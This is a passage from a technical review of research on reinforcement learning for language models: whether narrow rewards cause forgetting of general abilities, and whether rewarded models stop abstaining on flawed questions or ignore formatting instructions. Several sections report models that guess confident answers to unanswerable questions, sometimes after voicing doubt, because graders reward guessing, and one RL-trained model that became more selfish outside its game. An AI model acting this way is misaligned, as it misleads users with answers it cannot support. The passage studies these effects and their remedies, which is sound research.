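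Tolman's rats explored an unfamiliar maze, so they had something new to learn, whereas the mathematics models practised on text they had written themselves. The rats' learning stayed hidden until there was food to find, but the models' scores rose during the unrewarded phase. The models also faced the same kind of problem in both phases, so no new goal made previously unused information useful. Lampinen's mazes are much closer to Tolman's experiment, because the agents passed objects that didn't matter at the time and later had to find them. The agents usually couldn't find them without help from retrieval.

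## Do models lose general abilities after training on a narrow reward?

In the toy model, training weakened a cue that another task might have needed. Real networks also share weights between tasks, so RL on mathematics could damage a model's ability to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Several research groups have tested models on unrelated tasks before and after training. In most of their experiments, RL on a narrow task did little harm, and much less than SFT on the same problems. But there are exceptions, and some of the apparent losses and gains probably come from how the tests are scored.

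### The same problems with and without a reward

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Two others learned by SFT, each from a different set of correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The larger model wrote one set in "thinking" mode, which produces long passages of reasoning, and the other with that mode off.

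| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
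| Average of the four non-reasoning tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The RL copy improved most at mathematics and did not get worse on any of the four non-reasoning tests. The copy trained to imitate long reasoning (SFT) improved almost as much at mathematics, but its average on those four tests fell by more than half. Both methods raised scores on graduate-level science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7 with RL and to 55.9 with SFT. In programming, RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while SFT lowered it to 21.9.

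Not all these scores measure ability. In HaluEval, a model has to tell factual content from invented content, so guessing should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 probably means the model wrote something the marking program couldn't read as a verdict. Even the base model scored below 50. It also answered only 10% of the questions about a passage, although it solved 60% of a standard set of competition math problems. RL may have raised that 10% to 28% partly by teaching the model to finish its answers neatly. The losses on IFEval are harder to dismiss, because that test measures whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

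An example from Huan and colleagues shows what may have gone wrong. They asked the models to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then checked which tokens the base model would have ranked differently. Only 14 tokens had changed rank in the RL copy's email, compared with 158 in an SFT copy's email, where they included many instances of "wait" and "alternatively". The SFT copy could presumably still write an email, but had picked up a habit of deliberating from the mathematics solutions and applied it where it didn't belong.

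SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL did. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The two methods often need different rates, but an experiment with only one setting for each can't show that SFT necessarily causes this much forgetting.

### How the transferability index can mislead

To compare many models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each test, they calculate the change in score as a fraction of the starting score. They average these changes over the non-reasoning tests, divide by the same average for the mathematics tests, and multiply by 100:

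$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative change on non-reasoning tests}}{\text{average relative change on mathematics tests}}$$

The RL copy's scores rose by an average of 52% on the non-reasoning tests and 176% on mathematics, which gives an index of 29.3. A positive index is meant to show that mathematics training also helped on other tasks, and a negative one that it hurt them.

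The index is unreliable when a model has gained little at mathematics, because it divides by that gain. The copy that imitated long reasoning lost 65% on the non-reasoning tests and scores −41. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning lost only 45% but scores −250, about six times worse, because its mathematics scores rose by just 18%.

Low starting scores can also inflate the average gain. The RL copy's score on the passage questions rose from 10.0 to 28.2, which counts as a 182% increase and accounts for about 88% of its average gain on the non-reasoning tests. Without that test, the index would fall from 29.3 to 4.6. The RL copy still wouldn't have lost anything, but there would be much less reason to say that learning mathematics had made it better at everything else.

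Huan and colleagues also list indices for 15 other models. All nine that learned by SFT have a negative index, while five of the six that learned by RL have a positive one. But all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions. A base model has more to gain just from learning to answer in the expected form. The most useful comparison is therefore between two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and learned from a broader set of questions. The RL model has an index of 38.9 and the SFT model −56.6, so the methods still differ when the starting model is the same.

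### Why RL might change a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with the problem of learning rates by trying dozens of settings for both RL and SFT. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests. They then compared the least a model had to forget under each method to reach a given score on the new task. Scores on the unrelated tests barely changed as RL improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT, most steeply as the model approached its highest scores on the new task.

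Their explanation is that there are usually many ways to succeed at a task, and RL finds one close to what the model already does. Take a model that solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time. Suppose it also uses a third method once in a thousand answers, and otherwise fails. Training could make it succeed every time with any of these methods. The KL divergence measures how far each outcome is from the starting model:

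$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and q(y) is the probability after training.

| Methods used after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All three, in the same proportions as before | 0.9 |
| Only the 30% method | 1.2 |
| Only the 10% method | 2.3 |
| Only the one-in-a-thousand method | 6.9 |

The first row is the smallest change that removes every wrong answer. RL tends towards the first two rows because it strengthens answers the model already writes, especially the common ones. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so if the person or model that wrote them prefers the third method, SFT will move the model to the last row, even though all the methods are equally correct.

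Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, RL reaches the successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof requires each update to go nearly all the way to its target, and the set of models the network can represent to have a convenient mathematical shape. Real training doesn't satisfy either condition exactly. As the last section explained, training can make the common method even more common relative to the rarer one, which would lead to the second row instead of the first. The second row is still much closer to the starting model than the last row.

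### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task to test whether a larger KL divergence means more forgetting. They taught a simple network to recognise items of clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

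RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. One version of SFT taught the network to always answer 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one, which was correct but arbitrary, and this caused more forgetting than RL. Across both methods, the KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used.

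A network trained by SFT on the correct labels calculated to change it least forgot even less than the one trained by RL. RL therefore forgets little because of which answers it teaches, not because of the reward itself. SFT can preserve old abilities as well or better if it teaches answers close to the model's own.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the chemistry questions to test whether the benefit came from learning from mistakes, since RL makes wrong answers less likely and SFT doesn't. A model trained with a version of RL that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on-policy, on answers the current model had written.

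In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, but the researchers don't know why a larger shift on a new task should damage performance on old ones. KL divergence also depends on which model is treated as the reference. The proof uses one direction, while the forgetting results use the other. The choice hardly mattered in the digit task, where the two directions accounted for 93% and 96% of the variation, but nobody has shown that they are as interchangeable in large models.

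### When SFT on a model's own answers still forgets

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, repeated the comparison with four models from two families. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions, or solve arithmetic puzzles that involve making a target number from a given set. They then measured forgetting on the tasks the model hadn't been trained on, along with competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

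| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
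| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL caused almost no loss of performance on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. RL improved performance on the trained task more than SFT did in three of the six cases, so the small losses weren't a sign that it had barely worked. These runs included the KL term that many developers have dropped, but removing it made little difference except, again, for Llama models trained on the instruction task.

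Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy training explains the difference, but their results fit less well with the idea that KL divergence determines forgetting. When they used SFT to train a small Qwen model on general knowledge, with correct answers that the starting model had written itself, it lost 14.0 points elsewhere, even though those answers are about as close to the starting model as correct answers can be. The same model lost only 11.9 points when it imitated a much larger Llama model, although its KL divergence was three times as large.

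Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the problems removed most of the forgetting. This may be because of the cancellation described in the last section. If the model keeps writing new answers, the pushes towards one incidental wording or another should roughly cancel. With a fixed set of answers, the pushes don't cancel, and each pass strengthens whatever wording those answers happen to contain.

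Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which means a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation, far less than the 71% in *RL's Razor*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, and Chen and colleagues pooled tasks with very different KL divergences, from below 50 for general knowledge to hundreds for SFT on the arithmetic puzzles. Pooling could hide a strong relationship within each task. The comparison within the small Qwen model doesn't have this problem, and there the larger divergence went with slightly less forgetting. KL divergence is probably a useful warning sign, but it doesn't fully explain forgetting.

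Some of this forgetting may also be reversible. The Llama model's win rate on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after RL. The SFT model had probably started to treat every request as a puzzle, since it seems unlikely that 10,000 puzzles erased everything it knew about conversation. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining brought lost abilities back, though users can't benefit from an ability until it reappears.

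RL can also cause forgetting. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. RL moved the second hump to its target and left the first mostly unchanged, while SFT shifted part of the first hump to cover the target. When the target was further away, RL began to shrink the first hump too. A simulation this simple can't show how much a real model would lose, but it gives a reason to worry more about rewards for behaviour very unlike what the model already does.

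### Losses in models that read images

The clearest evidence that a narrow reward can damage other abilities comes from models that take images as well as text. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several publicly available reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The reasoning models were generally worse at perception and at coping with distorted images. The paper also mentions losses of faithfulness, but the six tests in this comparison cover perception, background knowledge and robustness. Developers had trained some of the reasoning models on worked examples of reasoning and others with RL, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards caused the losses.

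Phan and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL term for 500 steps on about 70,000 problems involving mathematics, photographs and charts. They also trained some copies to find objects in pictures and read text during the same run, a method called replay. The table shows five of the nine tests.

| Test | Starting model | Reasoning problems only | Plain replay | RECAP |
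|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| Questions from blind people about photographs (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| General questions about images (MMBench) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Training on reasoning problems alone lowered two of the nine scores and raised the other seven, including those on two tests of everyday image understanding. The only large drop was on a test where the model has to give a location in the picture, which the reasoning problems never required. The model did lose some ability at this task, but that is much narrower than a general decline in perception.

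As in Huan's experiment, some scores reflect the form of the answers more than what the model can see. Vision-R1-7B, one of the public models, scored exactly zero on questions about diagrams, while the starting Qwen model answered 68% of them correctly. Even a model that couldn't read diagrams would presumably get a few right by luck.

RECAP, the remedy that Phan and colleagues propose, adds a way to adjust the weight of each training objective. From the 20th step on, it measures at every step how quickly each objective has been improving and how much it fluctuates, then gives more weight to objectives that are still changing and less to those that have settled, such as putting the answer in the right format. The copy trained with RECAP scored higher than the starting model on all nine tests.

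Replay itself prevented most of the large loss, since every version of it kept the location score between about 65 and 67. This is to be expected because one of the replayed tasks was finding objects in pictures. The result shows that a model can keep an ability it is still trained on, but not that replay would protect abilities the developers hadn't thought to include. The benefit of adjusting the weights is less certain. By the values Phan and colleagues report for the later part of training, the largest weight would be only about 6% above the smallest, and it's hard to see how such a small difference could account for all of RECAP's five-point lead over plain replay in mathematics with diagrams.

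### Problems solved and then lost

A model can also forget how to solve the kinds of problems it is training on. Once all its answers to a problem pass, the model learns nothing more from that problem, but updates from other problems still change its weights. The model may then get worse at the first problem, with no correction until that problem comes up again.

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 700 problems during about 450 steps of GRPO. The model solved about 500 of them at least once. By the end, it was getting about 190 of those wrong, even though its overall accuracy had risen and then levelled off.

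Much of that number could be luck. Suppose a model never changes and has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems on every check. On the first check, it solves about 50, and none count as lost. On the second, it gets about 25 of those 50 wrong, so those 25 count as lost. After many checks, it has solved nearly every problem at least once, so the roughly 50 it gets wrong on any given check nearly all count as lost, even though the model hasn't changed.

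The same caution applies to another of the paper's figures. Qin and colleagues went back to problems that the model had previously solved on every attempt, and in 21% of these reviews it got some answers wrong. With the standard setting of eight answers per problem, a model that always had a 97% chance of being right would make at least one mistake about 22% of the time. These reviews also came from a run that already used the remedy described below, so they don't show what ordinary GRPO does.

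In a more careful test, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem on 292 problems that the starting model could solve, but no more than half the time. After GRPO, the model solved 41% of them more than 80% of the time, but it could no longer solve 11% (about 32 problems) at all. The starting model may have barely been able to solve some of these. Still, the result makes it likely that RL causes a model to lose some solutions while it gains others.

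The proposed remedy is to review problems that the model had mastered, using about 2% of the training prompts, and to schedule another review whenever it makes a mistake. This reduced complete forgetting from 11.0% to 6.8% and raised the average score on eight broader tests from 60.3 to 64.1. Reviewing randomly chosen problems that the model had already seen raised the average to 62.9, so most of that gain did not depend on how the problems were chosen.

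This kind of forgetting is different from a loss of general ability. The model trained with ordinary GRPO lost the ability to solve some individual problems, but it beat the starting model on all eight of the wider tests, including four of general image understanding.

### What comparisons of accuracy leave out

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that RLVR has side effects that accuracy alone can hide. These side effects, which they call the "RLVR tax", include worse judgement about when an answer is likely to be wrong, less reliable instruction following in long answers, greater safety and privacy risks from long reasoning traces, and less abstention, which the next section covers.

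Their evidence suggests that the reward isn't the only cause. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, on factual questions. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

| Models compared | Ordinary model | SFT on reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
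| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.496 | not tested | 0.317 |

In the 14-billion-parameter models, SFT and RL worsened calibration by about the same amount. In the larger Qwen models, SFT worsened it more than RL did. DeepSeek-R1, the RL model in the last row, was much better calibrated than the ordinary model. Tu and colleagues accept that the tax is not inevitable or unique to RLVR, since SFT on reasoning has similar effects.

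The evidence on instruction following is also mixed. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to produce long reasoning became worse at following instructions. But Huan's model scored 70.0 on IFEval after RL, slightly higher than before. Some of the lapses may come from the long reasoning itself, which gives a model more chances to drift from what the user asked.

The paper's warnings about measurement apply to losses as well as gains. Researchers often give a trained model more attempts than the model they compare it with, or use a different prompt or version of the test. When Tu and colleagues retested published models under matched conditions, some scores on a 30-problem mathematics exam differed from the reported ones by six to eight points, which is more than many of the losses described above. A one-point fall in reading text, as in Phan's experiment, is therefore weak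 evidence of a real loss by itself. The Llama model's 27.8-point loss from SFT would be hard to explain by differences in testing.

### A narrow reward can change behaviour broadly

Tests of ability can also miss a change in how a model tends to behave. Jiao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The model became more selfish in other tasks too.

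The model may have been just as able to cooperate as before but done so less often. A behavior rewarded in one game also spread to situations where nobody had rewarded it, which is the opposite of neglecting whatever the reward leaves out. Eisenberger and Cameron described a similar effect in children, who carried a lesson about accuracy or speed from reading to drawing and stories. Good scores on unrelated tests therefore don't show that a narrow reward has had only narrow effects.

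### Small models and short runs

The experiments that compared models before and after RL all used fairly small open models, and most of the runs were short.

| Study | Largest language model trained with RL | Length of RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 140 steps |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 billion | One pass through the problems |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 billion | Two passes |
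| Phan and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 steps |
| Qin and colleagues | 8 billion | About 450 steps |

Lambert describes RLVR as training models on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, far more than any of these runs did. A longer run gives a model more time to move away from its starting point. If that distance even roughly predicts forgetting, longer runs may cause larger losses than the small ones in these experiments. In Phan's experiment, the model trained only on reasoning became worse at perception than the starting model after about 100 steps.

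Larger models could lose either more or less general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on chemistry, but not their RL runs, with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started out better but had to give up about as much general ability to learn the new task. In Huan's list, the only RL model with a negative index, at −6.8, was also the largest, with 32 billion parameters. We can't tell from one model whether its size, its training recipe or the length of its training was responsible. To find out, researchers would need to test saved copies from long RL runs at several model sizes, using tests that none of the training had prepared the models for.

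## Do rewarded models stop noticing flawed questions, instructions and images?

A model could pass every test in the last section and still overlook something in the prompt that its reward never required it to use, such as a gap in the question. If outcome rewards narrow attention, the effect should be clearest in oversights like these.

Models often handle flawed questions worse after being trained to reason. But in many cases they notice the flaw and answer anyway, and training them to imitate long reasoning seems to do at least as much damage as RL.

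### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are

$$\text{answering: } p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p \qquad\qquad \text{abstaining: } 0$$

Since p can't be negative, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that this holds for all graders of this kind, even when the model is unsure which answer the grader will mark correct.

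For an unanswerable question, p is zero and answering earns the same reward as abstaining, so the reward doesn't directly encourage a model to answer. It does, however, discourage abstaining on hard but answerable problems. Suppose a model writes eight responses to such a problem, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so "I don't know" becomes less likely, as do the wrong answers. If the model learns from this to abstain less in general, it will also abstain less on flawed questions.

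### Maths problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether rewarded models stop noticing flawed questions. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make many of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and found that about 87% were unanswerable. The test set contains only problems that people had checked.

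In the original version of one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and then erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, so the list must have run to 69 and the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", other lists fit too. Given this altered version, a model trained by ordinary RL assumed there had been 18 numbers, which makes the list run from 27 to 44, and answered 37. A model that had practised on some unanswerable problems worked out that many lists were possible and wrote "I don't know".

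Shi and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with RL. The prompts told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before it was trained on answerable ones, and on 8% afterwards. The researchers call this drop the hallucination tax. After RL, the four models' abstention rates on three sets of unanswerable questions ranged from 0% to 16%.

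They then repeated the training with unanswerable versions in place of 10% of the problems.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems: ordinary RL | Same, with 10% unanswerable | Correct on 40 competition problems: ordinary RL | Same, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
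| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

On four larger sets of answerable problems, the drop was smaller, at no more than five percentage points. The smallest model hardly learned to abstain on the word problems, but it did much better when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

This fits the toy model with three cues, in which training ignored cue D until the reward depended on it. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because abstention rose on unanswerable factual questions too, in one case to 99%. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to write "I don't know" in reply to every factual question would have scored even better.

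The scoring also counted a response as abstention only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" where the final answer should go. A model that explained what was missing without using those words would have counted as answering. The experiment has no SFT comparison, so it can't show whether imitating solutions to the same problems would have done less harm.

### Where abstention falls during training

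*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of questions, including over 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows, depend on personal opinion or concern events too recent to be in the model's training data. A language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

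The best-known result compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science. However, both were trained by SFT alone, without RL, as *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports. One was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, an RL model, so it may have picked up R1's habits. Even so, the 24% figure measures the effect of imitating long reasoning, not of an outcome reward.

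Kirichenko and colleagues have more direct evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers published copies of the model from several stages of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during SFT and again during training on people's preferences between answers, then fell during RLVR. But on questions that leave out necessary context, abstention had already fallen sharply during SFT. The researchers suggest that the SFT examples contained few such questions.

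Every question in an ordinary test has an answer, so these tests wouldn't reveal that a model had become less willing to abstain. This may be why Tülu 3 otherwise seemed to keep its abilities.

### Did the models fail to notice?

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have overlooked the flaw, which would be a failure of attention, but it may also have noticed the flaw and answered anyway.

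When Kirichenko and colleagues had the judge read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty. The models had often voiced doubt and then given a definite answer. But counting this doubt as abstention also produced more false alarms on answerable questions, especially for s1, which its developers built to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of the doubt was therefore indiscriminate, and didn't necessarily mean that the model had noticed a flaw in the question.

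*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models noticed missing information and whether they abstained. A language model judged whether the reasoning had identified the missing information, and people checked its judgements. The paper tested two reasoning models before and after RL that rewarded abstention on questions with a missing premise. Before this RL, the models abstained on 21% and 19% of such questions. The table shows the results after it, assuming that a model never abstained without first noticing the missing information.

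| Model after RL | Didn't notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 12% | 53% |

Gu and colleagues focus on the middle column, but the figures in the first column are larger for both models. So failing to notice was the more common problem, at least after training that had already taught the models to act on what they noticed.

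Their remedy makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and abstain if it decides the question is unanswerable. This closed almost the whole gap between noticing and abstaining, which isn't surprising, since the reward required the final response to match the decision.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that when models identified missing information, they typically did so within the first quarter of their reasoning, so the rest may have been unnecessary. The study also tested people on some of the same questions. The 83 people in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they had to choose between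 "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before doing anything else, while the models only had a warning in the prompt that information might be missing.

Training also can't have erased the ability to abstain, because it is too easy to restore. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention just by adding instructions that described when a model shouldn't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can often detect that a question is unanswerable, and reports a method that improved their abstention without retraining. RL on answerable problems seems to make models less likely to abstain, but there is less evidence that it makes them worse at noticing flaws.

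### Instructions inside a maths problem

Another test is whether models follow a user's instructions about how to write an answer, since a program that checks only the final number doesn't check this. Fu and colleagues' MathIF benchmark adds one to three such instructions to each of 420 maths problems, such as to avoid commas, answer in Chinese or end with an exact phrase, and uses a program to check whether the model complied. Of 23 reasoning models, the best followed every instruction in only about half of the prompts.

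In a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions from a larger reasoning model. The table shows the number of prompts, out of 420, for which each model followed every instruction.

| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After RL | After RL with a small format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
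| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

Fu and colleagues describe a slight but consistent decline. With RL alone, only Qwen2.5-7B declined sharply, from 67 prompts to 44, and SFT caused an even larger drop in the same model. The other three lost between two and eight prompts, which could easily be chance. These models also followed so few instructions to begin with that their counts could not fall much.

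The last column shows results for models that earned an extra 0.1 for marking off their reasoning in the required way. This bonus prevented most of Qwen2.5-7B's loss, although the model's average mathematics score with it was 24.8 instead of 28.4. The bonus didn't reward following instructions about commas or closing phrases, so rewarding attention to one aspect of format may have helped with others. It didn't help the two models that specialise in mathematics.

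Huan's RL model, by contrast, followed instructions as well as before. It was tested on ordinary writing tasks, whereas MathIF puts the instructions inside the kind of problem the model was rewarded for solving. If the habit of ignoring everything but the answer is tied to maths problems, it would appear in MathIF. Huan's model was also twice the size of the largest one here, which could instead explain the difference.

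### What models see in a picture

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models that accept images with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were based on. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception. One counted three people in a picture of four. On average, the original models did best, those trained only by RL came second, and those trained by SFT and then RL came last.

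The researchers also found that the reasoning model they examined gave less attention weight to the image and more to the user's instructions than the original model did. The weight on the image fell further as the reasoning grew longer.

Part of such a fall can happen just because the text gets longer. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens. The image gets 91% of the weight. Once the model has written another 900 tokens, the image gets only 50%, even though the head still weights every token equally. This dilution doesn't explain why the instructions gained weight, so something else probably changed too. But as the first section explained, attention weights are a poor guide to what a model uses. A more informative test would be to alter the picture, say by removing one of the four people, and see whether the answer changes.

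The comparison between training methods is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues didn't train any of the models, and they acknowledge that their conclusions are observational. The models came from developers who had used different data. Among the seven-billion-parameter models, those trained only by RL wrote an average of 90 to 140 tokens for a perception question, while the two that had also gone through SFT wrote 163 and 188. The lower scores of the SFT models could therefore reflect their longer reasoning. In the controlled experiment by Phan and colleagues, RL on reasoning problems mainly hurt the ability to locate objects, while general image understanding improved.

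### Is it the reward or the longer reasoning?

Reasoning training usually makes answers longer, and length alone may cause some of these failures. Varying the length while keeping the model the same would test this.

Kirichenko and colleagues capped s1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model got more answerable problems right, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. When Fu and colleagues made a small model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, the model followed fewer instructions. Liu and colleagues adjusted their models' internal state to make the reasoning longer or shorter. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy on images first rose and then fell.

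Models seem to miss instructions partly because the instructions come long before the answer. Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, just before the model gave its answer. The share of prompts in which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 44% to 59%, although its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70% to 64%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been missing.

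Answer length also changes the effect of RL. Fu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model further with RL, using different limits on answer length. Answers over the limit received no reward.

| Limit during RL | Prompts with every instruction obeyed | Average score in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 17.1% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0 |
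| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8 |

The model trained with the tightest limit followed instructions slightly better than the starting model, and the one trained with the loosest limit followed them slightly worse. The largest change was only 12 prompts out of 420, so the table is weak evidence of a trend. Still, it gives no sign that rewarding correct answers must reduce attention to instructions when the answers stay short.

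By contrast, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One version of the reward depended only on whether the response was right, and abstaining counted as right when a question had no answer. The models learned to abstain more often, although the average length of their reasoning on unanswerable questions barely changed, from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. Long reasoning therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to abstain, provided the reward depends on it.

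### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a reward for stopping once the model has identified what is missing:

$$\text{reward} = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5e$$

Here a is 1 if the response is right and 0 otherwise, and e is the share of the reasoning that comes after the first sentence to mention missing information. Suppose a model writes 20 sentences, mentions the gap in the fifth and then abstains after the last. Three-quarters of its reasoning comes after the mention, so its reward is 0.625. If it abstained after the sixth sentence instead, its reward would be about 0.92.

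Abstention improved by about 15 percentage points on average, and reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points, compared with nine under a simple length penalty and two under a reward for correctness alone. The extra term made the models more efficient, but the correctness-only reward also improved abstention, so rewarding abstention at all may account for much of that improvement.

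Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a model both for abstaining and for explaining what was missing. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples and then with RL, where about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned 0.3, and correctly identifying the problem earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 and "I don't know" scored −1. All versions could also earn a point for correct formatting.

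| Version | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Also explains the problem correctly | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
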